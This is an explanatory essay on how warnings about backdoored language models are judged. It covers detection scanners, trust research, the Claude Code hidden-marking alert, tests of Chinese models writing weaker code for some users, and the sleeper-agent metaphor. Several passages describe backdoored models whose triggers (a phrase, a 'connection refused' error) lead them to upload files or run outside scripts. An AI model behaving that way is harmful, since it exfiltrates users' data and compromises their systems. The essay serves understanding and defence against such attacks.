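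Another approach is to monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The classifiers ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, and building them did not require knowing the trigger. This method cannot clear a model before use, because there is nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Accurate ranking also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the classifier wrongly flagged one normal prompt in 1,000, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

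Researchers can also study a backdoor's mechanism once they know its trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at the French research institute Inria studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The team found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and it could suppress the planted behaviour by switching off some features. But the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the response, so finding a sign of a backdoor does not necessarily show how to disable it.

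In 2026, a company that has a model's files can run a useful check for some kinds of backdoor, but it can't prove the model is clean. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean result should lower the estimate to about 0.12%. If only half of real backdoors are of a kind the scanner can find, the estimate should fall only to about 0.56%. In both cases, a clean scan is far more informative than 10,000 normal answers, which lowered the same estimate only to 0.99% in the earlier example.

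When a warning that a model may contain a backdoor comes with a scanner and instructions, developers can act on it instead of only worrying. People who use a model only through its owner's online service cannot run the scanner and would need to ask the owner for the results. Microsoft itself recommends treating the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Choosing words and numbers

People may misunderstand a warning even if every statement in it is correct. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental models approach to find out what an audience needs to hear. Researchers first diagram how experts think a hazard causes harm. They then hold open-ended interviews to learn what the audience believes, use a survey to find out how common each belief is, and write a message that addresses the gaps and errors that matter most for people's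 decisions. Finally, they test drafts on audience members.

Radon shows why this helps. Some people the researchers interviewed believed that the gas permanently contaminates a house, as long-lived radioactive waste would. In fact it decays within days, and better ventilation can solve the problem. Someone who believes the contamination is permanent might see no point in testing, and more information about lung cancer would not change that. Similar mistakes may undermine warnings about backdoors. A developer who thinks of a backdoor as malware will expect an ordinary malware scan to find it. Others believe, as one data worker told Mink and colleagues, that an attacker would have to get deep into a company's systems first.

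People usually reason better with counts than with percentages. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people problems with the same structure as the scanner example. About 16% of answers were right when the problems used probabilities, and 46% when they used counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found much lower averages of 4% and 24%, so most people get such problems wrong in either form. Counts can also make a risk feel larger, as they did for the clinicians deciding whether to discharge a patient. Giving the total with each count, and using the same total throughout, at least makes risks easier to compare.

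Writers may be reluctant to admit uncertainty for fear of losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on whether admitting it reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

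Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The range did not reduce trust in the source (the people who wrote the report), while the sentence reduced it slightly, from 4.55 to 4.19. In a second experiment, again only the sentence reduced trust in the number, but neither version reduced trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

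These results favour being specific, but not necessarily using numbers instead of words. The sentence contained less information than the range, so readers could imagine a much larger error. It is also reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. Readers interpret ranges differently, too. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several earlier studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

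The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. Uncertainty about backdoors is usually much greater. For example, the plausible values for the true rate of Qwen's upload attempts spanned a more than 200-fold range. Often it is also unclear whether somebody planted the behaviour at all, which a range cannot express. van der Bles and colleagues did not test that kind of uncertainty, so their results are encouraging for writers of backdoor warnings but don't show that admitting so much doubt is harmless.

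### An example of a warning

The following warning is about an imaginary model called Heron-8B. It includes totals along with counts and separates what testers saw from what they don't know. For most readers, the only step it lists is one check that takes a few minutes.

> A tampered copy of the language model Heron-8B, posted on a public download site on 3 May as Heron-8B-Fast, contains a backdoor. When a request includes the words "quarterly close", this copy writes a command that uploads the files in its working folder to an outside address. Testers saw this in 412 of 500 requests with those words and in none of 5,000 without them. The developer's version did not do it in any of 500 requests with the same words. The testers think somebody planted the behaviour on purpose, because it depends on one phrase and always sends the files to the same address. Nobody knows yet who did this, whether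 the copy has other triggers or whether anyone has lost data. The site counted about 2,000 downloads, but some people may have downloaded the copy more than once or never used it. Anyone using a copy of Heron-8B can check it in about five minutes by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one on the developer's website. If the codes match, the file is the developer's version and this warning does not apply, although a match cannot rule out other problems. If they differ, the remedy is to stop using the file and install the developer's version. If the copy could run commands and reach the internet, any passwords or keys it could read also need replacing. The testers will publish further findings by 1 July.

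## Who issues the warning and what they stand to gain

Anyone who had downloaded Heron-8B could compare checksums in five minutes, but few could repeat the testers' thousands of requests or judge whether someone had planted the behaviour. On those points, readers have to decide whether to believe the testers. Outsiders can check even less in most real warnings.

### Trust in place of knowledge

Psychologists distinguish a source's perceived competence from its perceived honesty. A security company may be able to find a backdoor but have a financial reason to exaggerate it, while an amateur may be sincere but mistaken. In 1951 Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed one, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all topics, a net figure of about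 23% of students moved towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with 7% when it was dubious. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with the source. Later research found that the gap disappears only under certain conditions.

Trust seems to matter most when people know little about a hazard. In 2000 Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 91 students about 25 hazards. Trust in the authorities responsible was strongly related to perceived risk for hazards the students knew little about, but not for those they knew well. This doesn't prove that trust reduces fear, because people may decide first whether they accept a technology and then trust whoever agrees with them, as Eiser, Miles and Frewer argued in 2002. A developer who likes Qwen's price might trust Alibaba for that reason alone.

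### Losing trust and gaining it

Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 imagined news items about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had a far stronger effect than good news. The only good news that made much difference was the creation of a local advisory board with legal power to shut the plant.

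Poortinga and Pidgeon found the same asymmetry in a 2004 survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, although reactions also depended on what people already believed. One weakness of Slovic's study was that the bad news tended to describe specific events, while the good news tended to describe general policies. White and Eiser reported in 2005 that the asymmetry varied with how specific the news was and how dangerous people thought the industry was. The asymmetry is therefore common but does not always hold.

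It can be reasonable to let one false statement from a supplier outweigh several true ones. Suppose an honest supplier's statements are true 99% of the time and a dishonest supplier's 80% of the time. The dishonest supplier is then 20 times as likely as the honest one to make a false statement, but the honest supplier is only about 1.24 times as likely to make a true one. It would therefore take about 14 true statements to offset one false one.

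### Choosing experts by their conclusions

Cultural cognition is the tendency to hold beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues measure those values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. For *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed about 1,500 American adults the credentials and views of fictitious professors who had written about climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. They varied whether each professor called the risk high or low. Participants were much more likely to consider a professor a trustworthy expert when the conclusion matched what people with their values usually believe.

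Judging an analyst by whether a warning fits one's existing beliefs may be partly sound reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor and a 50% chance that an unfamiliar analyst is reliable. Reliable analysts are right 90% of the time, and unreliable ones do no better than a coin toss. If the analyst reports a backdoor, the reader should lower the chance that the analyst is reliable to 26%. A reader who started out 90% sure of the backdoor should raise it to 62%, so the two can reasonably disagree about the analyst. But even the sceptical reader should raise the chance of a backdoor from 10% to about 21%, despite trusting the analyst less.

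Kahan's wider claims have a mixed record. A 2014 meta-analysis by Xue and colleagues found that cultural values had only modest correlations with perceived environmental risk. Kahan and colleagues had reported that people who are good with numbers show the most political bias when they interpret data, but in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no such association in a large American sample. In 2016, van der Linden objected that the theory mostly describes how opposing American political groups disagree about a few subjects. None of this research concerned backdoors. An American's reaction to a warning about a Chinese model may depend more on opinions of China than on Kahan's two scales.

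### Who gains from a warning, and who from silence

Many of the organisations best able to find backdoors make money from concern about them. Security vendors sell protection against backdoors, and AI companies that warn about a rival's model, as Cohere does about Qwen, sell competing models. Researchers gain attention when they find a backdoor, since conferences and reporters have little interest in a test that found nothing.

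Suppliers benefit when warnings are kept quiet. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the company Pillar Security reported a way to hide malicious instructions in a widely used type of model file. Hugging Face declined to classify it as a security issue. That decision may have been a fair technical judgement, but it also spared Hugging Face the work of dealing with the problem.

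Reassuring research can come from interested parties too. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported a test by CTGT, a company that sells distilled models, which are trained on another model's output. CTGT found that a model distilled from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, did not inherit its censorship. The result helps anyone who wants to sell models made this way, although CTGT says the ones it ships to customers do not use Chinese models. The test covered only one pair of models and did not check for backdoors.

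### How much to discount an interested source

Evidence from medicine supports some discounting of warnings from those who stand to gain. In the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that industry-funded drug and device studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Even if every experiment is competent, a company can bias its research by choosing what to compare and what to publish.

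But people can also discount a claim too much because of its source. In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when a government agency had. The doctors applied this discount to rigorous trials as well as weak ones, so they undervalued good evidence because of who funded it.

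How much weight a warning deserves depends largely on how often its source would issue it if there were no problem. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, and a vendor would publish an alarming report in 60% of cases with a backdoor and 30% of cases without one. The vendor's report should raise the reader's estimate to 18%. If an independent laboratory were just as likely to report a real backdoor but would raise a false alarm in only 5% of cases without one, its report should raise the estimate to 57%. Both reports are evidence of a backdoor, though the vendor's is weaker.

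A company's denial is also uninformative if the company would deny planting a backdoor whether or not it had done so. Attacking the accuser's motives adds little. When a leaked White House memo accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military, the company called the claims false and blamed a "rogue voice" who wanted to undermine a trade deal, according to a column in the Taipei Times. Even if Alibaba was right about the leaker, the memo could still have been accurate.

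Claims deserve more weight when they go against the source's interest or when outsiders can check them. Once a vendor publishes its method and data, readers can judge those instead of the vendor.

### China's alert about Claude Code

Governments issue backdoor warnings too, and they have commercial and political interests. On 8 July 2026 a cybersecurity platform under China's industry ministry said that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a "security backdoor". According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), it posed a "severe threat". The platform said the software could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent, and told users to uninstall or upgrade it.

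Chinese companies stood to gain from the alert about Claude Code. Stan (2026), in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, reported that analysts expected the alert to speed up a move to domestic products, including Alibaba's. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying its models a month earlier, and Alibaba had already told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools.

The central claim was nevertheless true, and nobody had to trust Beijing to check it. A developer who writes as Thereallo had published the relevant code on 30 June. As Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, explained, Claude Code tells the model the date in a short sentence, "Today's date is 2026-06-30." If a user had routed requests through an address other than Anthropic's own, the program did the following:

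1. It compared that address with a disguised list of Chinese companies, resellers and other services, and looked in it for the names of Chinese AI laboratories.
2. It chose one of four nearly identical apostrophes for the word "Today's" to record the results.
3. It wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens if the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi.

Four kinds of apostrophe and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. Hiding information in innocent-looking text like this is called steganography. Users who connected directly to Anthropic received the ordinary sentence. Thereallo thought the feature was not malicious, but that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". That fits Slovic's account of how people lose trust.

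The alert made the information sound more alarming than the code justified. A time zone gives only a very rough location, and the marker did not encode anyone's identity. But the published code showed that the same block of text could include the user's email address in plain text, which may be what the ministry meant by identifiers. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, found no evidence that the marker let anybody run commands, steal passwords or upload files. However, nobody outside Anthropic could see what its servers did with the marker.

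Anthropic's developers planted this behaviour, hid it and made it depend on a condition, so it resembles a backdoor. "Hidden tracking" describes it better, though, because they put it in the program around the model, not in the model's weights, and it gave nobody the unauthorised access that "backdoor" usually implies in software.

Anthropic did not deny that the code existed. Ars Technica (2026) quoted an Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, who called it an "experiment" from March meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the company responded to the alert by saying people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code at all. These statements explain whom Anthropic wanted to catch, but not why it kept the method secret from other users with a custom address,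 including companies with their own security gateways. Anthropic removed the code, but Malwarebytes, another security company, noted that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the feature.

The ministry was right about undisclosed monitoring and gave practical advice, but it went beyond the published evidence when it called the threat severe. A reader who dismissed the alert as Chinese propaganda would have missed a real problem that was easy to fix.

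### American warnings about Chinese models

American politicians were warning about Chinese AI at the same time. In April 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives had written to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), they said building products on Chinese models threatened "critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Their letter to Airbnb (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) also raised "large-scale theft" by Chinese AI laboratories. Their joint investigation was still going on at the end of July.

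According to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI* (2026), Airbnb said it used mostly American models and a limited set of open Chinese ones through approved providers. A Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected "baseless allegations and malicious smears". A State Department spokesperson complained that Chinese models censor dissent and promote Beijing's views. Theft, censorship and insecure software are not backdoors, and each calls for different evidence and remedies.

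In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives the most detail. The department's main concern was data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, its hosted service collects personal information, and Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to companies' systems. The department cited DeepSeek's own privacy policy and research by the company NowSecure, which had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It also wrote that the models themselves "present multiple threat vectors" (several possible routes of attack) and "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

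That evidence supports keeping government data out of DeepSeek's app. It gives an agency much less reason to avoid running a copy of DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers, because such a copy doesn't need to send anything to China. Yet the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency could reasonably avoid the remaining risk, particularly if it can easily buy an alternative, but it would be doing so as a precaution, without evidence that the weights contain a backdoor.

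Such caution also extends to American products. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* (2026) reports that in 2024 the House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot because data might reach unapproved cloud services. The next year, the House announced a Copilot rollout with more protections.

The DeepSeek order may have little practical effect. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that it applied to 102 agencies but that no public information showed any of them using DeepSeek. The department issued the order on 24 July and gave agencies 60 days to request exceptions. Counted from that date, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

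China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching" national security and said it would protect Chinese companies' rights. Chan (2026) reported in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* that DeepSeek itself had not responded to a request for comment. Fortune nevertheless ran Chan's story as *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (2026), and so attributed the ministry's response to the company. The ministry's reply was about American motives and did not address the servers, the privacy policy or the flaws in the app.

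### Tests of the code that Chinese models write

Two American companies have tested whether Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1 and several Western models. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the user and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. With no such description, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%.

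CrowdStrike described the rise as almost 50%, which sounds larger than eight percentage points. The rise was also among the largest differences from a great many comparisons, and chance tends to inflate the largest. The 19% may matter more to most developers, because nearly one answer in five was vulnerable even without any political subject. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line might have unintentionally affected the code it wrote. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour.

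Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American government contractor, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The technical appendix to its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), describes 3,389 test runs, of which the company scored 1,016 for vulnerabilities. When it asked the models to build an administration console for an American federal agency instead of an unspecified user, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

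The Qwen result deserves a follow-up. The claim that "three of four" Chinese models wrote worse code for the American government is less impressive because it counts a 5% rise. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times and stresses in its appendix how much answers vary between repetitions, so a difference that small could easily be chance. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below the American model's. The test included only one American model, so it can't show how much of the variation is related to nationality.

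Other parts of the appendix are hard to reconcile. Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs to refusals, but 70% of all runs went unscored, and the five models' average refusal rate on politically sensitive tasks was about 35%. It also states that every Chinese developer's model refused the China-related version of each task "in all cases", although DeepSeek's refusal rate was 8%. Help Net Security reports more than 2,800 trials, not 3,389. These inconsistencies do not account for Qwen's result, but they are a reason to want the underlying data.

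The appendix offers some evidence about causes. In its visible reasoning, MiniMax cited a rule against helping with military systems before writing unusually buggy code for an air-defence task. A general reluctance to do military work could produce that result without any hostility to the United States. The chart of vulnerability scores compares an American agency with a neutral user. Comparing the agency with the Chinese government, another of the test's 27 conditions, would better show whether a model treats Americans worse.

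Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and recommended that the government block Chinese models by default. Its statement that the models "did not generate backdoors" is more credible because it went against the company's interest. However, the statement covers only the code the models wrote. If a developer had secretly trained a model to write weak code for American agencies, the model itself would contain a backdoor even if the code contained none. Help Net Security reports that Booz Allen's evidence does not show deliberate insertion either.

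Both companies called the phrases they varied "triggers". A reader could easily infer a backdoor from that word, but Help Net Security kept the distinction between triggers and backdoors clear. Fedasiuk's essay, which came out before the Booz Allen tests, blurred it more. He began with experiments in which researchers planted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents. He then wrote that this was "not a theoretical problem", cited a count of 352,000 suspicious files on Hugging Face, and warned that companies using Chinese models inherit whatever "deliberately engineered backdoors" these might contain. Each statement may be defensible alone, but together they suggest that the suspicious files are evidence of backdoors in Chinese models' weights, which they are not. Albergotti wrote in July that nobody had supported the fear of such backdoors with solid evidence.

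### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has also treated an American AI company, Anthropic, as a security risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

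The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every AI developer has that ability, including the Pentagon's other suppliers, so to single out Anthropic, the government also needs a reason to think Anthropic is more likely to misuse it. An open disagreement about contract terms is some evidence that the company might resist certain uses, but poor evidence that it would secretly sabotage a model.

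The government had its own interest in the designation, which put pressure on a supplier that had asked for limits. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That court objected to the government's reason for acting, while the appeals court accepted that the government could act on the risk officials described. The two rulings can be reconciled because officials can raise a genuine risk in order to punish a critic.

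## Sleeper agents, brainwashing and science fiction

Few readers can check a backdoor warning, so many will judge it partly by what it reminds them of. Often that is a spy story in which an enemy secretly conditions someone to carry out an order when given a signal. The story comes from the early Cold War, and by 1961 psychiatrists and psychologists had discredited most of it as a description of real people. But it describes some features of a backdoored model quite well.

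### Hunter, Korea and the CIA

In September 1950 the journalist Edward Hunter warned readers of the *Miami Daily News* about "brain-washing", his translation of the Chinese phrase *xi nao*. Pick's *The history of brainwashing* says that Hunter popularised the English word rather than inventing it, and that he had worked in wartime intelligence and later with the CIA. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America*, Hunter described a process that turned its victim into "a human robot" with no outward sign of the change. He was much vaguer about how it worked, comparing it to witchcraft. The House Committee on Un-American Activities later consulted him, as recorded in its *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)* (1958).

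The Korean War seemed to prove Hunter right. Captured American airmen confessed to dropping germs on China and Korea, though the US military denied that they had. When the fighting ended in 1953, about 4,400 American prisoners went home and only 21 refused. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, declared that the 21 had changed sides against their will, the historian Rebecca Lemov recounts in Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025). The public had no other explanation for their refusal.

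Richard Condon turned these fears into a novel, *The Manchurian Candidate* (1959), which became a film in 1962. Communist captors hypnotise an American sergeant, Raymond Shaw, and send him home as a decorated hero who remembers nothing of the hypnosis. When somebody suggests he pass the time with a game of solitaire, he begins to play. Once the queen of diamonds turns up, he obeys the next order he hears, even an order to kill.

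The CIA had been looking for something similar for years. Marks writes in *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* that its work on controlling behaviour began in earnest in 1949, after Cardinal József Mindszenty, on trial in Hungary, confessed with a glazed look to treason he had apparently not committed. The Intercept (2026) reports that in October 1950 the agency chose 25 North Korean prisoners of war as its first subjects for "advanced" interrogation. The National Security Archive (2026) explains that officials thought they faced a "mind control gap" with the communist countries and were willing to try almost anything to close it.

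In January 1954 a CIA team considered whether a person could "be made to perform an act of attempted assassination involuntarily". Unredacted (2010) published the memo, and UPI (1979) reported that the agency called its mind-control plans purely hypothetical. According to a chapter of Marks's book hosted online by the Schaffer Library, the CIA official Morse Allen had already hypnotised secretaries into stealing secret files. In February 1954 he staged a version of the assassination idea by having one hypnotised secretary fire an unloaded pistol at another. Marks adds that even Allen doubted the result meant much, since a young volunteer had obeyed an authority figure and probably knew that nobody would get hurt.

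The CIA's best-known programme, MKUltra, began in 1953 and ran for more than ten years. Its researchers tried LSD, hypnosis, electroshock and sensory deprivation. The National Security Archive (2024), which has published more than 1,200 records on the programme, notes that the subjects were often American citizens who did not know what was happening to them. The CIA destroyed most of the programme's files, but nothing in the surviving ones suggests that it ever produced a programmed assassin like Raymond Shaw.

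Timothy Melley, a literary scholar quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, argues that brainwashing began as CIA propaganda and that the agency's own operations staff came to believe it. The dates only partly fit this account. If Marks is right, the CIA was already worried about mind control a year before Hunter's article, so Hunter may have encouraged the search but didn't start it.

### What happened to the prisoners

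The doctors and psychologists who examined released prisoners found no one like Shaw. Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, traced the interrogators' methods to ordinary police practice, much of it older than the Russian Revolution. Interrogators isolated prisoners, kept them hungry and short of sleep, questioned them at length and occasionally treated them kindly. In Chinese prisons, cellmates also criticized them constantly and sometimes beat them.

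These methods were brutal but unreliable. Interrogators pressed 78 captured airmen to confess to germ warfare, and 38 did. The amount of physical pressure did not predict who confessed. Former prisoners could vividly remember their treatment. The few civilians who came out praising their captors had mostly sympathised with China and socialist ideas before their arrest, and after some months most returned to roughly their old opinions. Hinkle and Wolff thought that few of the Americans who stayed behind after the Korean War had any real interest in communism. Most feared prosecution at home for collaborating, and their captors had promised them education and a better living.

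Edgar Schein, an army psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners of war, reached a similar view. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) report that the indoctrination was "not very effective". The Chinese had more success breaking up groups of prisoners, which led to collaboration without conversion. Marcia Holmes, a historian of science, told Smithsonian Magazine: "They're not sleeper agents, they're just extremely traumatized."

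The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied 40 Chinese and Western people who had been through the Chinese programme. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he rejected the popular image of brainwashing as an irresistible and magical technique. He was equally critical of the claim that American correspondents had made it up, because the programme was real and put people under enormous pressure. People both exaggerated and dismissed the danger of brainwashing, much as they now do with AI backdoors.

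The samples in these studies were small, and Hinkle and Wolff were consultants to the Defense Department who relied partly on experts they could not name. A perfectly conditioned assassin with no memory of the conditioning would also be hard to find through interviews. But the researchers largely agreed even though they studied different groups. The CIA had good reason to want a different answer, yet Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare* describes a report that Wolff and Hinkle finished for the agency in April 1956 that reached the same conclusion about police methods. An anonymous reviewer in the CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* found no evidence that scientists of any kind had played a significant part in designing the techniques.

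People kept using the word "brainwashing" after the evidence no longer supported it. Lifton described segregationists who claimed that "left-wing brainwashing" had influenced the Supreme Court and everyone else who favoured racial equality, and a woman who thought the Russians were brainwashing expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth. In *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint*, an undated CIA study, an analyst called the term "anxiety producing" and complained that its exotic associations made uninformed people credulous.

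### Raymond Shaw and the backdoored model

The table compares Condon's story with an AI backdoor.

| Feature | Raymond Shaw | A backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden controller | Communist agents, who give him orders | An attacker, who may never contact the model again |
| Signal | Solitaire and the queen of diamonds | A word, a date, an error message or another chosen input |
| Conduct before the signal | Ordinary | Ordinary in almost all tests |
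| Who is unaware | Shaw and most people around him | Whoever runs or uses the model |
| Earlier loyalty | To his country, until his captors override it | None needed |
| Intention | He obeys without knowing why | None needed |
| Number | One man | Every copy of the file |

The match is almost exact in that both Shaw and a backdoored model behave normally until they receive a signal. Both can also be triggered by accident. In one scene, Shaw overhears a stranger in a bar mention solitaire, then hears a remark about jumping in a lake, so he jumps in one. A user who has never heard of the attacker could set off a backdoor just as innocently, especially since fragments of a trigger often work.

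The idea of a hidden controller fits less well. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported a test of Lazarus, the method of planting a backdoor without retraining. A Microsoft researcher changed ten neurons, the small computing units of a model, and gave the model a server to repair. It behaved normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script. Nobody had to send a signal, because failed connections are common. Someone who imagines a handler giving a code word might guard against suspicious users and overlook ordinary events that an attacker could use as triggers.

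The Manchurian Candidate is most misleading about loyalty. Shaw was a soldier before his captors brainwashed him, so he had an earlier self to betray and perhaps to recover. A model that learned its trigger along with everything else in its training data has no such earlier state. If someone tampered with a finished model, a clean original exists, but the owner can restore it by reinstalling a file and doesn't need to win back the model's loyalty.

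A backdoor doesn't require the model to intend anything, either. The Lazarus researcher explained that one altered neuron can force the model to produce one token, and that an attacker can chain several together to write a command. The only plan involved is the attacker's. The spy images contradict each other, because a real sleeper agent knows whom he serves and lies about it, while Shaw doesn't know whom he serves. Writers use both images for the same backdoor, so readers may picture a model that secretly hates them or one that is the innocent victim of a crime, though neither is needed to explain the evidence.

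MKUltra's failure to condition people secretly is a poor reason to doubt that AI models can have backdoors. The CIA's subjects had memories, friends and reasons to resist, and the agency could not edit their brains. An attacker who has a model's weights can change them directly, start again if the change doesn't work and test the result thousands of times before anyone else sees it. Condon's device was fantasy when applied to soldiers, but laboratories have repeatedly built it into language models.

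### The story in titles, headlines and a budget request

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic popularised the spy image in AI with the title of their 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*. "Sleeper" fairly describes behaviour that stays dormant until triggered. But "deceptive" suggests a motive, so a reader who knows only the title could easily confuse a planted backdoor with a model that learned to deceive on its own.

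In a video script, Burden explains the paper and distinguishes between the two. Burden also notes that the researchers built their models to misbehave and that nobody knew of any such model in the wild. But the script opens with a scene that is much easier to remember than these caveats, in which imaginary AI systems run nuclear power stations safely for years and then cause meltdowns everywhere at once.

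Microsoft used dry terms when it announced its scanner in February 2026. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, it asked whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones, and whether a tester could recover their triggers without too many false alarms. The Register's *Three clues that your LLM may be poisoned* introduced the same research with the phrase "a threat straight out of sci-fi". Briefly's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned*, an aggregator's extract from the Register article, includes a joke that film-goers would expect "a homicidal AI and the end of civilization as we know it".

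The joke could alarm one reader and reassure another. In an online discussion of the article, one person asked why a writer would discredit a piece in its opening lines, and another replied that the writer was obviously joking. The joke gave neither of them any information about whether backdoors are common or harmful. The useful information came later, when the founder of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, said that anyone who claimed to have eliminated the risk was "making an unrealistic assumption".

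TechRadar's report on Lazarus began by comparing it to a sequel to *The Manchurian Candidate* in which someone has programmed an AI agent to "turn evil". But its headline was sober, and it ended by explaining that this backdoor is easier to find than most if a trustworthy original exists, because anyone who has the original weights can compare them with a suspect copy and find even tiny changes.

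Writers can also raise the alarm without mentioning spies. TWiT's *Can You Trust Downloaded AI Models?* (2026), a podcast summary that its publisher labels "AI-generated, human-reviewed", called the models "booby-trapped" and their backdoors "undetectable". By then Microsoft's scanner had caught most of the backdoors in its tests, so "undetectable" was too strong. The summary also cited hundreds of thousands of suspicious issues in open-source models without clarifying that these were not known backdoors. But it sensibly advised checking where a model came from and restricting what it can do.

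Every common name for the problem is a metaphor, including "backdoor". "Poisoning" draws attention to where the data came from, and "booby trap" suggests a mechanism without motives. Minnich and colleagues titled their post on hijacked coding agents *Trained to betray*, which again suggests disloyalty. A writer who wants readers to check their suppliers would probably do better to write about poison than betrayal, although nobody seems to have tested this.

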